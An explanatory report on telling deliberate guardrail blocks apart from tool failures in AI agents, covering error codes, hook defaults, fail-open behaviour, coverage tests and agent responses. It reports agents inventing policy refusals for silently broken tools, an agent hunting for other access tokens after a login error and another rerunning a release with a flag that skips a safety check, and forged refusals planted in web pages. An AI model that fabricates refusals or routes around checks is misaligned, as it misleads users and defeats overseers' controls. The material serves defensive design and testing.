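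None of these failures is a deliberate block, whatever the agent tells the user, because no component with authority refused anything. A guardrail cannot fix them because it can only stop calls. Siu and colleagues calculated that blocking every unauthorised call would raise the share of pairs with both answers correct from 49% to only 63%.

An agent can also invent a policy to explain a broken tool. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) defines an "unfaithful safety refusal" as a response that blames a privacy rule, a law or a missing permission when a tool has silently failed. The tool returns a success code but no usable data, and nothing in the prompt or the tool descriptions forbids the request. The paper calls it an "honest surrender" when the agent instead attributes the missing data to a technical failure.

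The clinic's receptionist could therefore read "I'm not allowed to share that record" after a real block, a silent tool failure, or no tool call at all. But the host's log shows a refusal in the first case, a completed call with an empty result in the second, and nothing in the third.

### Status codes and system errors

Software has long used fixed codes to indicate why a request failed. The table gives the standard meanings of the most relevant HTTP status codes and of four errors defined by POSIX, the standard that Linux and similar operating systems largely follow.

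| Code | Standard meaning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP 401 | The request lacks valid credentials | Whether the credential expired or someone cancelled it |
| HTTP 403 | The server understood the request and refuses it | Which policy applies and who can change it |
| HTTP 404 | The server found nothing, or will not disclose that something exists | Which of the two is true |
| HTTP 429 | The client sent too many requests in a given time | How long to wait, unless the server adds this |
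| HTTP 451 | The server denies access because of a legal demand | Whether the item exists |
| HTTP 5xx | The server made an error or cannot fulfil the request | Whether the action took effect |
| EPERM | The operation needs privileges or ownership that the program lacks | Whether a sandbox or an ordinary setting is responsible |
| EACCES | The file's permissions forbid this kind of access | Whether someone intended those permissions |
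| EROFS | The file system is read-only | Whether the cause is a policy or damage |
| EIO | A physical input or output error occurred | Whether the program wrote part of the data |

Codes 403 and 451 are the clearest signs of a deliberate block, and 5xx and EIO are the clearest signs of a failure. Code 451 is the most informative, because its standard recommends that the server explain who made the legal demand and under which law. But even these codes depend on what the developer chose. If the clinic's guardrail crashes and the host fails closed, one developer might return 403 and another 503.

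A 2023 standard called *Problem Details for HTTP APIs* lets a server attach a machine-readable problem type to any error, so a 403 could carry the type "recipient not verified". A fixed label like this is called a reason code.

### Errors from tools and guardrails

The Model Context Protocol, the open standard for connecting models to tools, has two kinds of error. A protocol error covers an unknown tool or a malformed request. A tool error is an ordinary result with an error flag, used when, for example, an outside service fails or a date is in the wrong format.

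Neither a protocol error nor a tool result flagged as an error has a dedicated field for a policy refusal. A server that checks credentials can also return HTTP 401 or 403 before the request reaches any tool. The same refusal could arrive in any of these three forms, depending on where the developer put the check. The specification recommends passing tool errors to the model so that it can correct its call, which makes more sense for a badly formatted date than for a refusal.

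Some agent software separates guardrail errors from tool errors. ai-tool-guard's *Error Handling* documents a library that wraps each tool in a series of checks. If a check stops the call, the library raises its own type of error with one of eight reason codes. Errors from the tool itself pass through unchanged, so a developer can tell the two apart with one line of code.

The guardrail group still mixes several kinds of event. The codes for a policy denial, a rejected approval request and a suspected prompt injection indicate refusals. Another code means a rule requires approval but nobody configured a way to ask for it, which is a fault in the guardrail's setup. Only the codes for a policy denial and a rejected approval request come with a full record of the decision, including the rules that matched.

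The code "output-blocked" is the most misleading for an action with outside effects, because it means that the tool ran and a filter then withheld the result. If the clinic's email tool returned this code, the report would already be in the recipient's inbox. The library's sample message to users for this code is "I cannot share that information."

### When everything becomes text

A program can respond differently to each reason code, but if the host turns every error into the same sentence, the model receives neither the code nor any indication of whether the tool ran.

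Text also makes it hard to tell where a refusal came from. "Access denied" could come from the guardrail, the mail server or a web page that the agent just read. An attacker who controls that page could write a false refusal, or a false notice that an earlier refusal no longer applies. A program can check which component raised an error, but a model that receives everything as a single block of text can only infer the source from the content.

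The model's existing assumptions also affect how it interprets an error. Joshi gives the example of a prompt that wrongly tells the model it is not working in a sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command with "operation not permitted", the model takes this to mean that the machine is broken.

The host can preserve most of the distinction by writing its message from a structured record. Joshi proposes that every refusal name who refused and state that the action did not happen. A web page can still imitate this format, so the host should also keep its own messages separate from what tools return.

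### Thirteen ways a call can end

Joshi lists 13 ways a tool call can end, drawn from building a host called Crewroom. The middle column below sorts them using the four conditions.

| Ending | Kind | Message to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Success | The output, or a note that there was none |
| Failed | Tool failure | The error text |
| Malformed call | Invalid call | Nothing ran, why, and how to correct the call |
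| Refused by a limit on calls, time or spending | Block | The call did not run, and the model should finish with what it has |
| Refused by an extension | Block | The extension's explanation |
| Refused by the current mode | Block | Permission denied; other tools may work, and the person decides |
| Refused by a built-in guard | Block | What the guard protects and what to do instead |
| Refused by a rule, a safety check or a person | Block | Who refused, and that the call did not run |
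| Approval request closed unanswered | No verdict | The call did not run, nobody refused it, and the model may ask again |
| Interrupted | Stopped | A fixed sentence about the interruption |
| Discarded | Replaced | The host is retrying the reply that contained the call |
| Not run because the reply was lost | Depends on the cause | A different sentence for each cause |
| Unknown after a crash | Unknown | The outcome is unknown, and the model must check before repeating the call |

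Of the 13 endings, five are blocks and only one is an ordinary tool failure. A host that sorts every call into "success", "blocked" or "failed" would have to misreport several of the others. For example, an unanswered request might be reported as a block, and a crash partway through sending an email might be reported as a failure that seems safe to repeat.

These 13 classes come mainly from one developer's experience with one program, so other hosts may need different ones. Crewroom's code has 21 distinct outcomes that fall into these classes, and the main test covers only nine scenarios.

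A host can also have the categories but report them inaccurately. In all three tests in which Joshi interrupted a running command, Crewroom reported that the command had stopped before completion, but the command ran to the end. In another test, the model's provider refused to answer and Crewroom reported an empty reply, so the user would have mistaken a refusal for a technical fault.

### Finding the layer that refused

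A call may pass through several layers of policy, and who can change the outcome depends on which layer blocked it. *RUNTIMETICKETS* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) presents a method for identifying that layer. Its guardrail protects agents that load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, often written by strangers. A malicious skill might send the correct report to the intended person but also send out the user's passwords.

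The host first sets an overall budget and a broad grant, which lists the places any task may send data to. For each task, a language model then drafts a narrower "ticket" that states who should receive what, and how much. A program that doesn't use a language model checks every outgoing message against both the host's limits and the ticket.

This program initially records the same reason for a refusal whether the host never permitted the destination or the ticket left it out for this task. Gao and colleagues therefore recompute each refusal and attribute it to the host's grant, the host's budget or a rule in the ticket.

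If several ticket rules refused the same message, the method sets aside the rule about the message's content and checks which other rules would still refuse it. The main reason is the first of these in a fixed order, or the content rule if no other rule would refuse.

Of 1,473 refusals in their tests, 798 were for destinations outside the host's grant and none exceeded the host's budget. The other 675 came from the ticket:

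- 395 messages failed the check on their content.
- 206 were going somewhere that the host permitted but the ticket did not.
- 73 exceeded the amount that the task allowed.
- 1 had content that the guardrail could not read.

At the clinic, an administrator would have to deal with a block caused by the host's grant, while the receptionist might resolve one caused by the ticket by describing the task more fully. If they weren't told which had caused it, both would see only that the guardrail had blocked the action.

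Anyone with the ticket and the run's records can repeat the calculation. Gao and colleagues did so for 246 runs and reproduced all 3,009 of the guardrail's decisions. This is good evidence that the records match the rules, but not that the rules were right. When two rules would both have stopped a message, the choice of main reason is a convention, so the record should ideally list both.

The one unreadable message belongs in a separate category. Gao and colleagues' guardrail denies a message that breaks a rule, but defers a message when the guardrail lacks a fact it needs to apply the rules. A deferred message does not go out unless the host resolves the question, for example by asking the user. A deferral therefore means that the guardrail could not evaluate the action, not that the policy forbids it.

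### A sample record for the clinic

Suppose a clinic's agent tries to email blood test results to an address that staff have not verified. The clinic could keep a full record of the refusal and give the agent a shorter version.

| Field | Full record | Version for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Call | Email tool, call 4817, 14:02 | Call 4817 |
| Outcome | Deliberate block | Deliberate block |
| Did the tool run? | No | No |
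| Refused by | Clinic guardrail, policy version 12 | Clinic guardrail |
| Reason code | RECIPIENT_NOT_VERIFIED | RECIPIENT_NOT_VERIFIED |
| Rule | Rule 2: staff must have verified the address | Omitted |
| Evidence | Address list loaded at 14:00; address absent | Omitted |
| Other rules that would refuse | None | Omitted |
| State of the guardrail | All checks completed | Omitted |
| Would repeating the call help? | Not until staff verify the address | Not until staff verify the address |
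| Who can resolve it | Front-desk supervisor | Front-desk supervisor |

If the mail server had failed instead, the record would show that the guardrail allowed the call and that the server stopped responding at 14:02. If the host could not tell whether the message had left, the answer to "Did the tool run?" would be "Unknown". If the address list had failed to load, the outcome would be a guardrail malfunction, and the evidence field would show that no list was available.

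Detailed reasons for a block can disclose sensitive facts. Suppose a patient has asked the clinic not to share her HIV test with a particular doctor. The reason code "HIV_RESULT_RESTRICTED" would reveal that the test exists to anyone who can read the agent's conversation, and the agent might repeat the code in a reply to that doctor.

Detailed reasons can also help an attacker. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, warn that someone could use precise feedback to adjust a forbidden request until it passes. Their design gives the model only coarse errors, limits the rate of requests and controls access to the detailed record separately. That record contains reason codes and digital fingerprints of the evidence instead of its original text. It also allows short free-text summaries, which could still leak information, and their tests do not check what the summaries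 mean.

The clinic can withhold its reason for a block and still tell the agent that the block was deliberate. In the HIV test example, the clinic could tell the agent that clinic policy blocked the email, that nothing was sent, and that the privacy officer can help. That is enough for the agent to stop trying, even though it doesn't learn why the email was blocked.

A vague message can make a deliberate block look like a malfunction. When ai-tool-guard finds that a tool's definition has changed since the developer approved it, it blocks the call as a security precaution, but its sample message for users is "That tool is temporarily unavailable."

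Sometimes a refusal reveals the information it is meant to protect. If an outside agent requests a named person's record from a clinic, "access denied" may confirm that she is a patient. "Not found" protects her better, provided the clinic gives the same answer for people who have no record. The clinic's own agent usually already has data identifying her as a patient, so hiding the refusal from it would protect little and might lead it to tell a doctor that a record does not exist.

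## When the guardrail itself malfunctions

The clinic's sample record has a field for the state of the guardrail because the guardrail itself may be broken. Staff will find out within minutes if it breaks and stops every email, but if it lets every email through, the agent will appear to be working normally.

### Four faults and who notices them

Suppose a report went to the wrong address, or a legitimate email never left. Any of four faults in the guardrail could be responsible:

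1. The guardrail gives no verdict, for example because the checking program crashes or times out.
2. The guardrail gives the wrong verdict on a sound policy. It might fail to match an address that staff have verified or, if it uses a model, misjudge what the receptionist asked for.
3. The guardrail faithfully applies a badly written rule.
4. The guardrail never sees the action, because the email leaves by a route that it does not cover.

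A crash and a wrong verdict are malfunctions of the checking program. If a rule is badly written, the program works, but someone has to correct the rule. If the guardrail never sees an action, the program and its rules may both be fine, and someone has to add a check or block the route the action took.

Whether the receptionist notices depends mostly on the direction of the error.

| Fault | If it stops a legitimate email | If it lets a forbidden email through |
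|---|---|---|
| No verdict | Every email fails at once, so staff notice quickly | Emails go out as usual, with at most an error notice |
| Wrong verdict | The receptionist may complain about one email | The log shows a normal approval |
| Badly written rule | The same kind of request fails every time | The log shows a normal approval |
| Unseen action | Cannot happen | The guardrail's log shows nothing |

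Someone who notices that a guardrail has failed may still misidentify the cause. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a thread on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user believed that the tool never ran their check. Cursor did run it, but on Windows an invisible character at the start of the input made the input unreadable, and the check's error handling then allowed the command. The check had correctly blocked the same command in the user's manual test because the test input lacked that character.

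### Failing closed and failing open

When a guardrail gives no verdict, the host still has to do something with the call. Suppose the clinic's list of verified addresses fails to load at 9:00, and an engineer repairs it at 11:00. Each email in between goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes the email, and the host asks the guardrail for a verdict.
2. The guardrail cannot load the list, so it returns an error or nothing at all.
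3. If nothing comes back, the host waits until a time limit expires.
4. The host applies a default that somebody chose in advance. If it fails closed, it does not run the email tool. If it fails open, it runs the tool as though the guardrail had allowed the call.
5. The host tells the agent what happened and should record that there was no verdict.

Suppose the agent tries to send 40 reports that morning, and one has an unverified address. If the host fails closed, the 39 legitimate reports are late, perhaps including one that a cardiologist needs before an afternoon procedure. Failing open gets those 39 out on time but sends one patient's results to a stranger.

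The clinic can choose a different default for each tool. Failing closed is better for email because staff can phone the cardiologist instead. It is harder to justify for a tool that looks up a patient's allergies, which is why emergency access to health records needs its own arrangements.

An attacker who crashes the guardrail gets past the policy if the host fails open. If the host fails closed, the attacker can only stop the agent from working, which is a nuisance but exposes no records.

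Users have reported both problems on Cursor's forum. In *Agent Shell hard-locks*, a software fault prevented the user's check from starting. The user had set it to fail closed, so the agent could not run shell commands, sometimes for minutes at a time. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a check returned a decision to block a command, but in a broken format, and Cursor let the command through. The reply agreed that failing open is the wrong default for security checks.

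Operators may not know what their guardrail does by default when it fails. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tests Oathpost, a guardrail system that Shaw built. When Oathpost has no usable decision on a call, by default it lets the call proceed and raises an alert. It does so even for agents whose policy is fully in force, so Shaw advises operators to change the setting for every such agent.

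### What a hook's exit code means

Coding agents show how easily a developer can build a check that fails open by accident. Claude Code lets users write hooks, which are small programs that it runs at set moments, such as just before a tool call. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code. Anthropic's current documentation gives these meanings for a hook that runs before a tool call:

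| What the hook does | By default | If set to block on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with 0 and prints a refusal | Blocks the call | Blocks the call |
| Exits with 0 and prints nothing | Leaves the decision to other permission checks | Same |
| Exits with 2 | Blocks the call | Blocks the call |
| Exits with 1 or another code and prints no decision | Does not stop the call | Blocks the call |
| Fails to start, times out or prints an invalid answer | Does not stop the call | Blocks the call |

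Programs on Unix-like systems conventionally return exit code 1 when they fail, so a developer may mistakenly use it to mean "refuse". The developer then gets an error notice, but the hook doesn't block the action. A mistyped file path has the same effect on every call, because the hook never runs.

A hook that produces no output does not approve the call either. Anthropic describes such a hook as having no decision to report, so Claude Code's other permission checks still apply. The protection that remains after a hook fails therefore depends on how strict those checks are.

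The setting in the last column is a recent addition. When it blocks an action, the error message states that the hook failed or timed out and that the setting caused the block, so the agent can tell a broken hook from a refusal. Cursor uses the same convention, in which exit code 2 blocks the action. Any code other than 0 or 2 means the hook failed, and the action proceeds by default.

### Reporting "no verdict" instead of "forbidden"

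A host that fails closed should report "no verdict", because "forbidden" would be false when the guardrail never judged the email.

The false reason also leads people to try the wrong fix. The receptionist would ask her supervisor to verify an address that staff verified months ago, and the list would stay broken. Anyone reviewing the log would find 40 policy refusals in one morning and might suspect an attack on the agent instead of a missing file.

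Gao and colleagues' guardrail makes this distinction when it defers a message instead of denying it. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a checker with three outcomes that stop an action. It returns "deny" for a definite violation or mismatch, and "indeterminate" when it cannot reach a conclusion, for example because the check needs too much computation. It returns "reauthorize" if the policy or the relevant facts have changed since the last approval.

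An agent that receives "no verdict" might try to send the report another way, since nobody has forbidden the email. The message should therefore add that the agent needs a verdict before sending the report by any route, and name the person who can repair the guardrail.

A fault in Oathpost shows what happens when software does not distinguish these outcomes. One component sometimes stopped before requesting a decision. Shaw found that, in sessions that failed closed, it refused the call, gave an incorrect reason and left no decision record. It would also have refused calls that the policy allowed. In sessions that failed open, it reported to the user that a trial mode had let the call run, even when the policy was in force.

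### A rule that blocked authentication

*NOMOS*, which describes the compiler that turns written policies into rules, reports a case in which the guardrail's program worked but the rule was faulty. A shop's policy required the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of a conversation by finding their account from an email address, or from a name and zip code. The compiler's language model turned this requirement into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer.

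The rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using the blocked tools, but those tools included the two account lookups needed for authentication. No other tool could satisfy the rule, so no conversation could have got past this point.

A structural check caught the defect before the rule took effect and removed the two lookups from the list of blocked tools. The same defect occurred in 4 of the 53 rules that the model proposed for the shop.

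If the shop had enforced the original rule, each refused lookup would have been a deliberate block, because the guardrail would have checked the call against a rule it was authorized to apply and refused it. The block would also have been a mistake, because the policy required the agent to make that call.

A later refusal would be harder to classify, because someone who examined it alone would find nothing wrong with it. If the agent then tried to change an order, the guardrail would correctly block the change because the customer was unauthenticated, but the customer would be unauthenticated only because of the earlier mistaken blocks.

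The structural check also examines each rule separately, so two rules can both pass and still cause a deadlock if each blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other. The researchers wrote such a pair, and the guardrail loaded it without reporting a problem. The clinic would probably discover a deadlock like this only by running the agent.

### A booking that used up its confirmation

The other case in *NOMOS* comes from a test with an airline agent, whose policy requires explicit confirmation from the customer before any change to the booking database. The events happened in this order:

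1. The customer confirmed a booking.
2. The agent called the booking tool, which rejected the call because some data was in the wrong format.
3. The agent retried the same booking without asking the customer again.
4. The guardrail blocked the retry, because the first attempt had used up the customer's confirmation.
5. The agent apologised for a "system restriction" and transferred the customer to a human agent, naming the rule in its summary.

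The first attempt was an invalid call, since no policy stopped it and the booking tool worked as designed. The retry failed because of a deliberate block. Whether the block was also mistaken depends on what the customer's "yes" covered.

The researchers consider the block correct. They treat a retry as a new event that needs its own approval, because an agent that retries by itself can depart from what the customer agreed to. For example, it might change the flight while correcting the format. On a looser reading, the customer's approval for one booking still applied because the airline had not yet made it. The block would then be a mistake caused by a badly written rule.

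Many of the guardrail's other refusals raise the same question of whether one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together. The researchers had a judge review 109 calls that the rules would have refused in recordings of successful airline and shop conversations, and the judge considered 57 of them permitted. In 48 of those 57, the disagreement was over this question.

A narrower rule could satisfy both readings in the booking case. The guardrail could restore the confirmation if the tool rejected the call before changing anything and the retry differed only in format. It should not do so after a timeout, because the first booking might have gone through. Even under the existing rule, the customer could have fixed the problem by confirming again, but the agent never asked them to.

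### How many actions a control can check

An action that never reaches the guardrail leaves no entry in its log, so finding one requires a second source. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares the guardrail's log with the records of a sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles nearly all file and network activity. It then classifies each action as checked, bypassed, or prevented by something other than the policy, such as a network block.

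The researchers identified 15 paths by which an agent's decisions can take effect and eight ways to arrange the controls, then worked out which paths each arrangement would check. The table leaves out paths where the answer depends on how an organisation sets up the system.

| Where the control sits | Paths checked, out of 15 |
|---|---:|
| No control | 0 |
| Gateway in front of remote tools | 1 |
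| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1, plus 1 prevented |
| The same, with local tools also routed through the gateway | 3, plus 1 prevented |
| The host's own permission checks | 5 |
| The host's permission checks and a gateway | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the agent's process | 5 |
| Operating system kernel | 13 |

Five of the paths get past every arrangement except the one in the kernel, so combining the others would not cover them. However, a control in the kernel can detect file names and network addresses but not the tool call behind them. At the clinic, it could record that the agent contacted the mail server but not check whose report was attached.

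Toyoda and colleagues then ran 15 test actions under each arrangement. They scripted the agent's decisions so that every run attempted the same actions. The host's checks combined with a gateway covered 7 of the 15, and the other 8 took effect unchecked. The kernel product also covered only 7 because it monitored only certain kinds of operation, although a control in that position could in principle have checked all 15.

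These two arrangements covered entirely different actions, so together they might have checked 14 of the 15, but the researchers did not test the combination. The lack of overlap supports their advice to combine controls at different layers.

The test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on analysis. An action marked "checked" may also have received the wrong verdict, because the method measures coverage, not accuracy.

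### One policy at four points

An organisation that combines controls will want them to apply the same policy in the same way. The clinic might check emails both in the code around the email tool and in a network proxy that carries all the agent's traffic. If the two disagree, whether a report goes out could depend on which route the agent used.

Shaw measured this with differential testing, which gives the same input to systems that should behave alike and compares the results. Oathpost can intercept an action at four points: a wrapper in the agent's own code, a gateway for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a network proxy, and a hook in a coding agent. All four get their decisions from the same central program. Shaw ran 1,540 test cases through the wrapper and compared the results from the other three points with the wrapper's.

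| Interception point | Cases compared | Different results | Cases it could not carry | No decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool gateway | 345 | 0 | 1,195 | 0 |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 0 | 367 | 0 |
| Coding-agent hook | 347 | 0 | 1,188 | 5 |

There were no disagreements in 1,865 comparisons, which covered the verdict, the reasons for each decision, and any changes to the arguments. The audit log also had exactly one matching record for each call.

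The hook gave no decision in 5 cases, or about 1.4% of the cases it could carry. Shaw's 180 hand-written cases did not reveal this fault in five runs. It appeared only after Shaw added 1,360 generated cases with unusual but valid inputs.

Coverage was much lower than agreement. The gateway and the hook could each handle fewer than a quarter of the cases, and the proxy about three quarters. Most of the shortfall for the gateway and the hook came from how Shaw had configured the test software, so their real coverage may be better. Nobody has yet tested whether they would agree on the cases they couldn't handle.

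Agreement among the four points also does not show that the verdicts were right. All four get their verdicts from the same program, so an error in it would make them all wrong in the same way. One developer ran these tests on their own system with artificial cases, so other products may behave differently.

### Tests for a working guardrail

The simplest test is to attempt something the policy forbids. The clinic could create a fictional patient and an email address that it controls but never verifies, then propose emailing the patient's report to that address. A working guardrail will block the email. Because the patient is fictional, a failure would not expose any real patient's data.

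Toyoda and colleagues run a test like this before every measurement, because a program that has started may not be ready to enforce anything. Their software proposes an action that the policy must deny, and continues only if the control refuses it and a record of the refusal appears. The clinic should repeat its test for every route the agent can use, and send it through the real host each time. The Cursor user's manual test passed because it skipped the step that caused the fault.

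The clinic should also test the guardrail by breaking it on purpose. Anthropic suggests asking Claude Code to run a harmless command while a hook's script is missing. Claude Code should refuse if the hook is set to block on failure. At the clinic, an engineer could make the address list unavailable and propose an ordinary email. The email should not be sent, and the agent should receive "no verdict".

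A guardrail that refuses everything would pass all of these tests, so they should also check that calls known to be permitted go through. *NOMOS*, for example, caught a reversed rule by replaying recordings. A phone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check but would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

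Replaying recordings takes little work because they already exist, but a successful conversation can still include a call that the policy forbade. Replaying also can't test a rule for a tool that no agent used in the recordings. The clinic can test such a rule by writing a few permitted cases, such as an email to a verified test address with the imaginary patient's consent on file.

Each test needs an expected verdict written by a person. Oathpost evaluates every request with two separately written programs and gives no verdict if they disagree. Shaw made 350 small changes to these programs and the code they share, of which 343 produced a usable result. In 66% of those, the two programs disagreed on at least one test case, so Oathpost would have detected a problem. Another 25% went undetected, although some of these changes may have had no effect on behaviour. Five errors in the shared code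 made both programs wrong in the same way, and only the hand-written verdicts caught them.

Every refusal must leave a record, which should include what the guardrail received. Shaw deliberately removed the arguments from calls before they reached the decision program. In 97 of 217 cases, the verdict stayed the same, so only a comparison with the original call revealed the loss. If the clinic's host dropped the names of attachments, nobody would notice until the clinic added a rule about attachments and found that it did nothing.

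Records of allowed calls are just as useful. Once a day, the clinic could compare the mail server's list of sent messages with the guardrail's list of approved emails. A message without a matching approval either bypassed the guardrail or was sent while the guardrail was failing open. The other tests cover only the routes that somebody thought of, but this comparison can reveal any unapproved email that passed through the clinic's mail server.

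The clinic should repeat the tests after every software update, including updates that seem unrelated. In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, a Cursor user reported that a new version blocked actions when a hook returned an empty answer, which earlier versions had treated as permission. Anthropic warns of the opposite change on Windows, where installing Git for Windows, a common tool for managing code, stops some Claude Code hooks from blocking calls when the hooks fail.

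## What agents do after a block and after a failure

A working guardrail stops one call, and the agent then chooses what to do next. If the clinic's guardrail blocks an email to an unverified address, the agent can tell the receptionist, ask a supervisor to verify the address, or look for another way to send the report to that address.

### The right response to each

After a tool failure, the agent should try to recover, because the policy already allows the result. It can correct a badly formatted address, resend an email after a brief overload, or use another permitted route if the server stays down.

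Sending a request again is safe only if the first attempt had no effect or the service can recognise a repeat. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) counts a retry after a timeout as justified if the agent has proof that the call did not run, or if the service guarantees an idempotency key, a label attached to a request so that the service performs the action only once even if it receives the same label twice. Without such a key, the clinic's agent should check the sent folder before it emails the report again.

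A small change in wording can lead a model to make the wrong choice. In one test, Liu and colleagues gave models a valid key and an extra one, and changed only the description of the extra key. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as "Candidate recovery key". Two related models, Sol and Terra, made no mistakes.

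If no permitted method works, the agent should report the failure. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should not act, applies this standard when a necessary tool keeps failing. It also accepts an answer that marks which parts the agent could not verify. An agent fails the test if it invents the missing information, or works around the failure and presents the result as complete.

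After a deliberate block, the agent should stop, ask someone with authority over the policy, or continue only in ways the policy allows. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) gives an example of the last option. A coding agent wrote a search page with a security hole and tried to upload the code to a shared server. The paper's guardrail, FORGE, blocked the upload because the new code hadn't been scanned, and named the scanner to run. The agent ran the scanner, fixed the hole it detected, scanned the code again and uploaded it.

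This agent met the requirement that had caused the block, so it did not evade the policy. It would have evaded the policy if it had copied the code to the server with a different command. At the clinic, the agent can meet the requirement by asking a supervisor to verify the address, but attaching the report to a calendar invitation would be evasion.

### Two opposite errors

An agent that treats a block as a failure looks for a way around it. Anthropic lists two cases from its internal incident log. After a login error, one agent began searching the computer's settings for other access tokens. Another ran a command to release software, and when a safety check stopped the release, it repeated the command with an option that skips the check.

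An agent that treats a failure as a block gives up on work that the policy allows. For example, if a clinic's mail server is down for ten seconds, the agent might stop trying to send a report, and the cardiologist might never receive it. The agent may also tell the receptionist that a rule forbids sending the report, when no such rule exists.

For most outgoing messages, mistaking a deliberate block for a malfunction is worse than the reverse, because the agent may then send a message that nobody can take back. An agent that can't tell whether it was blocked or something failed should therefore ask before trying another route, at least when the action is hard to undo.

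### Twelve coding agents under unexplained restrictions

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, tested what agents do when nothing tells them that a policy has stopped them. They ran 12 coding agents, each a model paired with its host, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of work done through typed commands. Each agent tried every task three times at each of three policy levels:

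- **Control.** The agent had administrator rights, open internet access and permission to change any file.
- **Non-root.** The agent had an ordinary user account, with no new limits on files or websites.
- **NIST-derived high.** The agent had an ordinary account with no way to gain more rights. It could reach only a fixed list of approved websites and change files only in a few working folders.

The operating system and a network proxy enforced these limits, and the agents saw only ordinary system errors. A blocked website returned HTTP 403, a write to a protected folder returned EROFS, and a privileged operation returned EPERM. These errors include no information about a policy or who could change it.

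A strict policy can make a task impossible, so the researchers looked for a permitted solution to each of the 89 tasks. They found one for 82. The benchmark's own solution still worked for 50 of these, and they wrote new solutions for the other 32. Of the remaining seven tasks, six required changing a protected folder and one required data from a blocked website.

The table gives the results for the 82 solvable tasks, with 2,952 runs at each level. It leaves out the 0.4% of runs that ended in errors outside the agent's control.

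| Policy level | Success | Timeout | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Control | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| NIST-derived high | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

The strictest policy reduced success by 7.4 percentage points. About 59% of the added failures were timeouts and 37% were wrong solutions, while the number of early stops barely changed. The agents kept working, which was reasonable on tasks that had a permitted solution.

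Agents spent some of their effort on actions that were blocked. Under the strictest policy, 675 of the 2,051 runs with complete records included at least one block. Runs that hit a network block had 10.5 of them on average, while runs that hit a block on privileged operations had 1.4. On one statistics task, the policy blocked the main source of the software in 31 of 36 runs. The agents then tried one source after another until they found an approved one that had it.

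Davidovich and colleagues also ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the strictest policy. The policy roughly tripled the median cost of both tasks. The success rate stayed at 84% on one task and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. The researchers read all 200 restricted runs and traced the extra cost almost entirely to workarounds, such as building a program from source code when the agent could not install it.

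Over all 89 tasks, the policy lowered Grok 4.5's success rate by 7.1 points and raised its cost by 167%. It lowered Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 18.3 points and raised its cost by 21%. With only three attempts per task, smaller differences between agents may be due to chance.

It is hard to judge whether the workarounds were acceptable. An organisation may leave a website off its approved list because the site is unsafe or because nobody has needed it yet. Getting the same software from an approved source may be unwelcome in the first case but is sensible in the second, and the agent gets the same 403 error in both. The study measured the downsides of the restrictions but did not test how well they protect a system.

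The categories also don't measure how honestly the agents reported their failures. An "early stop" is a failed run that was among the shortest tenth for its task, so an agent that worked for an hour and then correctly explained that a restriction had stopped it could count as having produced a wrong solution.

The study did not test refusals labelled as policy decisions, so it cannot show whether a label would have saved the agents time or led more of them to ask for help.

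### A bare denial and an explained one

The tests of LeanGuard, the guardrail whose rules come with a mathematical proof, varied the message the agent received after a block. In one set of runs on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the agent learned only that its call had not run. In the other, it also received the rules the call had broken, the supporting evidence and a plain hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange.

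Agents that received this feedback repeated refused actions less often. *LEANGUARD* reports that blocked calls fell from 983 to 719 across the five models. Qwen3.5-2B made 1.9 blocked calls for each distinct refused action with bare denials and 1.4 with feedback.

Agents also recovered more often, meaning they met the missing requirement and the guardrail then allowed the action. Recovered actions rose from 34 to 48, or from 5.5% to 9.1% of the distinct actions refused, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Many of the refused actions should never run, which limits how high this percentage can go.

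When denials came with feedback instead of bare, task success rose by 2.2 to 5.8 points for four of the five models, although the overall gain of two points could be due to chance. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, did 4.7 points worse with feedback. The feedback probably did not cause most of that drop, because 35 of the 43 tasks that this model solved only with bare denials involved no denial in the run with feedback.

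These results support explaining a block, mainly because it reduces pointless repetition. They don't show which part of the explanation helped, since the agents received the rules, the evidence and the hint together.

### The same error, delivered differently

Where an error appears in the conversation can matter as much as its wording. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, studied this with 13 open models of 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. They sorted errors by the correct next action:

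| Kind of error | Example | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | The service is briefly unavailable | Repeat the same call, if repeating is safe |
| Fixable | A required value is empty | Correct the value and call again |
| Unrecoverable | The service refuses access | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the situation |

The first experiment used 60 invented scenarios with tools that only read data. When the error arrived as an ordinary tool result, five of the six main models retried the call after at most 37% of temporary faults, and one of them never did. Adding a sentence about what to do next improved the response to temporary and fixable errors in five of the six models. Moving the error, without advice, into a note in the user's part of the conversation also improved it in five of the six.

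However, one way of moving the error caused Llama-3.1-8B to keep calling tools after an unrecoverable error. This method deleted the failed call from the conversation and attached the note to the user's earlier request. Even when the note told the model not to call any tool again, it continued in all 60 cases. When the researchers put the note in a new message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60 cases.

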